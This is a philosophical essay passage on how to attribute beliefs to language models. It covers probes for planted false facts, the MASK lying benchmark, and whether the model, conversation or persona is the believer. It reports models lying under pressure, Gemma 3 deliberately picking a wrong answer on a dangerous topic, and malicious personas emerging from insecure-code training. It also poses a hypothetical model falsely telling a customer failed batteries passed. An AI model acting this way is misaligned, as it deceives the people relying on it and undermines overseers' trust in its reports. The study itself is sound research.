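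In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model. They trained probes to separate true claims from false ones, including the planted ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Detecting a falsehood didn't show that the model disbelieved it, because one probe responded partly to how unusual a claim seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

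Sutradhar and Roger instead measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle of the model's computation. In the original model, these words surfaced much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the model trained to believe such facts, the results for false and true facts were similar, yet this model often gave up the false facts when challenged. The absence of such words inside a model is therefore poor evidence of how firmly it will hold a belief.

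Sokol and colleagues suggest probing a model at the moment it starts agreeing with a user's false claim. If the probe still marks the Earth as round when the model calls it flat, the model may only be going along with the user. If the reading changes, the belief may have changed, or the probe may have stopped working in that conversation. We could check by testing the probe on unrelated facts at the same moment. If it still marks "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Spain" as false, it is probably still tracking truth. If it gets those wrong too, its reading about the Earth is weak evidence of what the model believes.

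### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the state should mostly mark true claims as true on subjects the model ought to know about. They require this partly because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare the requirement to Davidson's principle of charity.

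Coherence requires the state to represent a claim and its negation as opposites, and to assign the same truth value to two sentences that mean the same thing. It should also handle combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity means the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means the state should help guide what the model does.

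A model could use the same code for truth everywhere and still have conflicting beliefs, so a uniform code doesn't show that the model has one belief state. For example, a probe might mark the cube law of gravity as true while the model solves problems and as false while it checks a text. A model could also mark truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic and still have consistent beliefs, just as a bilingual traveller could keep consistent notes in two languages. To look for fragmentation, we have to check whether a model marks the same claim as true in several settings.

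The standard of use helps us decide whether a conflicting verdict belongs to a second belief state. Suppose a probe shows that the model still represents the square law as true while it calculates with the cube law. We could test whether the model uses that representation by altering it. If the model then stops finding the mistake in the text but calculates as before, its knowledge of the square law guides one task and not the other. If nothing changes in either task, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use, and we have no reason to call it a belief.

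In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal states affect a model's answers. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with misleading information, such as the false claim, attributed to Encyclopedia Britannica, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal states one at a time into a separate run of the same model, which described what each state was about. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each company.

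If "Nissan" comes up for 2,400 of 8,000 internal states and "Fiat" for 1,600, their scores are 0.3 and 0.2. In the experiments, the model tended to give the answer with the higher score. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the representation of one answer, they got the model to choose it between 67% and 85% of the time.

These representations clearly have some effect on what the models do, but they may not be beliefs. A state about Fiat could be part of a thought that Fiat didn't make the car, though averaging over thousands of states reduces this problem. Some prompts also told the models to treat the user's claims as authoritative, so Fiat could score highly because the model was about to say "Fiat", whether or not it represented the claim as true. Two answers competing within one line of reasoning also don't amount to two belief states, because someone with a single belief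 state, with credence 0.6 in Nissan and 0.4 in Fiat, would consider both too.

### Lying requires a belief

Lying means saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. If a model has no belief about a question, its answer can be wrong but can't be a lie. A test for lying therefore has to measure what the model believes as well as what it says.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built from 1,500 scenarios. Each scenario gives a model a reason to make a false statement about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. In separate conversations without that pressure, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If not, they record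 that the model has no belief about that fact.

"The MASK Benchmark" counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model expresses without pressure. A model that says the poverty rate was 9% both with and without pressure is honest but inaccurate. A model that knows the correct rate, 11.4%, but says 9% under pressure is accurate but dishonest. Among the ten models from 2025 or earlier whose results are listed, the share of scenarios that produced lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

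Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to lie more. Part of the reason may be that these models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and a false statement counts as a lie only if the model's neutral answers are consistent. Suppose two models both make false statements under pressure half the time. If one has a consistent belief in 90 of 100 scenarios and the other in 60, the first will be counted as lying about 45 times and the second about 30.

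Ren and colleagues treat a model's answer to a neutral question as what it believes in every context. A one-state theorist can accept this if nothing in the scenario gives the model new information, and Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that did. But on the fragmentation view, a neutral question may reveal only the belief state that the model uses for neutral questions. Lewis pointed in different directions for north on Nassau Street and on the train, but he wasn't lying in either place. To show that a model is lying, a fragmentationist would need evidence that the model believes the truth in the conversation where it makes the false statement.

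### Which of two statements the model believes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that catching a model in a contradiction doesn't show which statement it believes. With people, we can often tell from what they do. If a man says that the ice on a pond is safe but walks around it, we infer that he thinks it is unsafe. But a chatbot mostly acts by writing text, so its two conflicting statements are the same kind of evidence.

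It also helps to know what someone wants, because different combinations of belief and desire can fit the same behaviour, as they did for Ann and Ben. We can be fairly sure that a dog heading for an unattended sandwich wants to eat it, but we know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie, even though it would have given a different answer without the prompt.

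Models sometimes make false statements without trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues describe how Gemma 3 27B chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject, then told the user it had done so deliberately. They also found that several models judged most of the MASK scenarios they saw to be unrealistic. In one scenario, Gemini played a guard assuring the president that a facility was secure, and wrote its reply like a scene from a novel. It may only have been acting out the role.

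Ren and colleagues have some independent evidence that MASK detects lies. After GPT-4o had responded to the scenarios, they removed the pressure and asked it whether its statements had been true. Its answers matched their classifications 84% of the time, which shows that it could usually tell which of its statements were false when it wasn't under pressure. But it was judging them in a new situation, as people do when a reminder leads them to form a view on the spot.

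Researchers who plant a false fact in a model still have to check whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues point out that this requires the same kinds of tests as any other belief. Researchers can't assume the planting worked, since Slocum and colleagues' model accepted the cube law in some tasks and rejected it in others.

MASK is still useful because it measures how often pressure makes a model contradict its neutral answers. That matters to a customer who wants accurate information, whatever the model believes. To find out whether those contradictions are lies, Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation and studying models that act as well as answer questions.

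Suppose a model runs a warehouse where a batch of batteries has failed a fire test. When we ask neutrally, it answers that the batch failed. Then a manager tells it that the company badly needs a sale, and it writes to a customer that the batch passed. In the same conversation, we have it decide whether to store the batch on an ordinary shelf or in a fireproof room that costs more. We also check what it writes when the customer already has the test report, and what it advises when the customer asks where to keep the batteries.

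| Why it says the batch passed | Where it stores the batch | If the customer has the report | Its advice to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is lying | Fireproof room | Admits that the batch failed | Any shelf will do |
| The conversation changed its belief | Ordinary shelf | Questions the report | Any shelf will do |
| It has a separate belief state for customers | Fireproof room | Questions the report | Any shelf will do |
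| It reassures customers out of habit | Fireproof room | Still says that the batch passed | Keep them somewhere fireproof |

These predictions are rough. A liar with some concern for the customer might recommend a fireproof cabinet, and a model that sincerely believed the batch had passed might change its mind when it saw the report, depending on how much evidence it had for that belief. The storage decision is also evidence of what the model believes only if the model wants to prevent fires. We could check this by seeing where it stores other batches when no customer is involved. If it pays for the fireproof room for failed batches and uses the ordinary shelf for those that passed, then its choice of the fireproof room for this batch is good evidence that it believes the batteries failed, even though it tells the customer they passed.

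## Which thing holds the belief: the model, the conversation or the character?

The warehouse test works only because one conversation handles both the storage and the letter to the customer. Suppose the company instead used two instances of the model. One read the fire test report and sent the batch to the fireproof room, while the other never saw the report and told the customer the batch had passed. The letter would be false, but neither instance would have lied, so we have to decide what counts as one believer before we can say that a believer is divided.

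With people, it is usually clear who holds a belief. Lewis had one body, and on the train he could remember being on the street. With language models, one body doesn't correspond to one memory. A conversation may run on machines in several cities, each of which may be handling many other conversations. Two conversations can use the same weights without either having access to what happened in the other. A single conversation can also contain several characters.

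### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by a committee. A third of the writers believe one set of statements, A. Another third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article is unsigned and has one writer, who includes only what he or she believes.

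Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. The model was inconsistent from one article to the next, but most articles kept to a single set. A probe on the model's internal activity early in an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

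A simplified version shows how an unsigned article can be evidence of what its author believes. Suppose A and B are sets of ten statements each, with none in common, and authors choose at random from the statements they believe. An author who believes only A produces any particular A statement with probability 1/10, and an author who believes both sets produces it with probability 1/20. So each A statement doubles the odds that the author believes only A. Starting from even odds, five A statements in a row raise the odds to 32 to 1, and the chance that the next statement also comes from A is 32/33 + (1/33 × 1/2), or about 98%.

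Andreas concludes that only the authors the model imitates have beliefs about these statements, and that the model as a whole has none. He thinks the same is true of real models trained on text by people who disagree, and he criticises Hase and colleagues for looking for beliefs in a whole model. But the people who write real training text agree about many things. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is in Spain, for example. Andreas's argument is therefore weaker for widely agreed claims than for the ones people argue about.

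### The trained weights

The best argument for treating the model as the believer is that its conversations have much in common. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, they changed what it said in every later conversation. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning also suggested that instances start with similar opinions. If every conversation had a separate believer, we would still need the weights to explain why those believers agree about the baking temperature.

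The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), rejects the view that the model holds the belief. According to *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, he has three reasons: a model is abstract, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. We could answer the first by saying that the believer is the model as it runs. The second is harder to answer. If a user mentions that her dog has died, the model's later replies take this into account, but its weights don't change. The weights may store what all the conversations have in common, but a believer that learns about the dog must include something besides the weights.

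### A single conversation

Chalmers thinks we talk to a thread, which is a series of runs of one or more models, each continuing the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The cart also runs on machines around the world, but a customer can easily say what is in it.

Chalmers attributes only quasi-beliefs to a thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his explanation that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. With this definition, he can count quasi-beliefs without deciding whether they are beliefs.

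The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in the conversation lasts long enough to hold a belief. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process consecutive steps of the same conversation, and only the written record connects those steps. He calls the persisting conversation partner an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the written record is only a small part of what connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can use at every later token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to the previous 100 tokens. Some of what the links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

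This evidence also counts against part of Chalmers's view. Suppose the company switches to a different model after the words "His hunger". The new model reads the text so far but doesn't get the first model's plan to end the line with "rabbit", so it might end it with "habit" instead. On Chalmers's view, the same thread continues, but Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind has taken over. They don't think that moving the same model's conversation from a machine in Virginia to one in Texas replaces the believer, because the model can reconstruct nearly the same internal states from the text.

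Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also favour the conversation as the holder of belief, but on interpretationist grounds. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they propose that instances want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives them. No single description of this kind fits a whole model, because different prompts give it different goals.

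### A character in many conversations

A persona can appear in one conversation, disappear, and return in another. Many people have written to Chalmers about an AI that seemed to emerge from their long conversations with a chatbot, which he calls Aura. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again with the same model, and gradually brings Aura back. We would naturally say that she has recovered the same character. On one of the views that Beckmann and Butlin defend, she has also recovered the same mind, made up of the mechanisms that operate whenever the model adopts that persona.

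Their best evidence is that some personas are stable and appear without anyone asking for them. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code never did. Training other models on bad medical advice or dangerous sports changed their internal activity in very similar ways. The simplest explanation is that the models already had a malicious character available, and that each kind of training made it more likely to appear.

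Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had turned into Aura, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they slightly altered the results stored from its own earlier replies, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

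Suppose the assistant says it isn't conscious, and thirty turns later, as the persona Aura, says it is. One believer has changed its mind if the conversation holds the belief, but two believers disagree if the persona does. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but we normally count him as one person with one set of memories. Aura can likewise draw on everything the assistant learned earlier, which favours counting one believer.

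The persona view faces a different problem when two conversations run at once. If one user tells Aura that an election was postponed and another tells Aura that it went ahead, a single believer may hold both beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. But a person can usually remember what she believed earlier, while neither conversation has access to the other.

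### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. On a strict reading, this means there are many characters but no believer. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) notes that as models improve, even people who know how they work find it harder not to feel that they have met another mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he also suggests that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. If so, we shouldn't expect one way of counting believers to be right in every context.

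Role play can still involve a believer. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes two people playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a servile bard. We could predict the game by attributing beliefs to both players and both characters, but attributing them only to the players works just as well, since Roberta's beliefs about the queen explain what the queen does. The players' beliefs also explain what happens when somebody steps out of character, so the believer is Roberta rather than the queen.

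Keeling and Street think the assistant in a chatbot is different, because they see no counterpart to Roberta behind it. They argue that without the assistant character, the model has no unified psychology that would explain its answers. They conclude that the assistant is plausibly a believer in its own right, and that it exists in the exchange with the user rather than inside any one model. It can therefore continue when the company changes models, just as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* continues when a new man takes over the role.

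### Three answers about an electric fan

Some people in South Korea have long feared that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan on can kill you. Suppose a user asks a model in English whether it is safe, and it answers as the assistant that it is. In a second conversation, it plays a grandmother who warns that the fan will kill you by morning. In a third, a user asks the assistant in Korean, and it replies that opinions differ. This example is invented, but the accounts give different counts for it:

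| Who the believer is | Believers | Beliefs about the fan |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One | Safe, if the other answers are acting and tact; otherwise its beliefs conflict |
| Each conversation | Three | Safe; safe, while acting the grandmother; unsure |
| A persona across conversations | One, the assistant | Safe in English, unsure in Korean |
| Each character in a conversation | Three | Safe; deadly; unsure |
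| Nobody, because it is all role play | None | None |

In the persona row, the grandmother is a role rather than a second believer. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which a persona can play without changing much underneath. Keeling and Street's reasoning about Roberta might also lead them to treat the grandmother as a part the assistant is playing.

We can test whether she is. Suppose the user, still playing along, mentions that their own bedroom is dangerously hot in real life and asks whether to turn the fan off. If the reply drops the warning about fans or works around it to keep the user cool, the belief that fans are safe still guides what the model does. Beckmann and Butlin report a similar difference for the villain Voldemort. An assistant playing him refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed further into the character doesn't refuse them.

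*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looks inside a model to test whether, when it plays a figure from the past, it also represents the beliefs of that period as true. Beckmann and Butlin report that convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth mostly intact, while training that produced a malicious persona changed them more. But they also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction for truth inside a model depended on the persona. So the grandmother is probably only a role the model plays, but a deeper change of character might bring different beliefs.

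This helps to answer an objection from Congdon. He points out that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, and he thinks something so easily reversed is a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state. But one instruction can also reverse what Roberta says without changing her beliefs. The objection is strong only if the instruction also changes what guides the model's decisions outside the role.

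The Korean answer needs a different test, such as asking the assistant in Korean to write safety rules for a hotel. If the rules allow fans at night, its hedging was probably politeness. If they forbid fans, the doubt affects its decisions as well as its words, and anyone who thinks the assistant is a single believer has found a real conflict in its beliefs.

The number of believers we count sometimes makes no difference to what we should expect from the model. If two users ask in English and both hear that fans are safe, there are two believers on the conversation view and one on the persona view. Both views predict the same answers, and both predict that new information from one user won't reach the other's conversation. The model's answers can't settle which view is right, though the choice might matter for deciding who is responsible for a false answer.

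### Making the believer smaller

The answers about the fan may conflict if the model is the believer, but not if each conversation is a separate believer. We could remove a contradiction within a conversation the same way, by dividing the conversation into two believers. Congdon argues that threads exist, if at all, on the scale of single tokens, and a believer that lasts for one token never has time to contradict itself. If we always divided believers this way, they would be consistent by definition, and we would learn nothing about the model. Norby made a similar complaint about calling a fragment "active" whenever it guides behaviour.

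One reply is that a believer this small is useless for prediction. In the simplified encyclopedia, anyone who treats the whole model as one author must consider the next statement equally likely to come from A or B. Someone who assumes a new author for each statement can't do any better. But after five A statements, someone who assumes one author per article will be about 98% sure what comes next. Goldstein and Lederman likewise require that we not divide a system too finely. They would have us choose the believer that gives the best predictions, even if it sometimes contradicts itself.

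Someone who thinks the conversation holds the belief can also point out that its boundaries don't depend on the answers, since we can find out which text a model had available before we read what it wrote. The boundaries between characters are less certain. Beckmann and Butlin need characters to be separate regions in a model's internal activity, with real boundaries between them, but they admit that the evidence so far is partial. The study that mapped the range of characters covered 275 roles in three fairly small models. If characters blend into one another, a theorist could draw the boundary wherever two answers happen to disagree.

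Some conflicts remain even if the conversation holds the belief. Andreas quotes a passage from a GPT-3 model in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her when she was a child. The one-third of his encyclopedia articles that mix A and B also contradict themselves. A model that approved the fan in English and forbade it in Korean within one conversation would be another example.

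Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) measure consistency in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define a character as a set of scores on behavioural tests, and count a model as playing it consistently if its scores vary little over a stated set of prompts. In one test, a model loses a mark for coherence if it agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, but denies that blackbirds have wings. Because the prompts are fixed in advance, a model can do badly, and the models they tested differed in coherence.

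We can also choose a believer that is too large. If a wife thinks the fan is safe and her husband thinks it is deadly, neither is inconsistent, but the couple would be if we counted them as one believer.

We could divide people too, and say that Lewis on the street and Lewis on the train were two men, each with consistent beliefs. We don't, because each of them would have to live with what the other did, and because Lewis could recall both sets of beliefs together. When he did, he gave up two of them. Neither the English nor the Korean conversation about the fan will include anything from the other unless someone copies text across. Even then, the assistant in the Korean conversation could treat the English answer as somebody else's opinion, and it might have no more reason to change its mind than the husband does when his wife tells him to leave the fan on.
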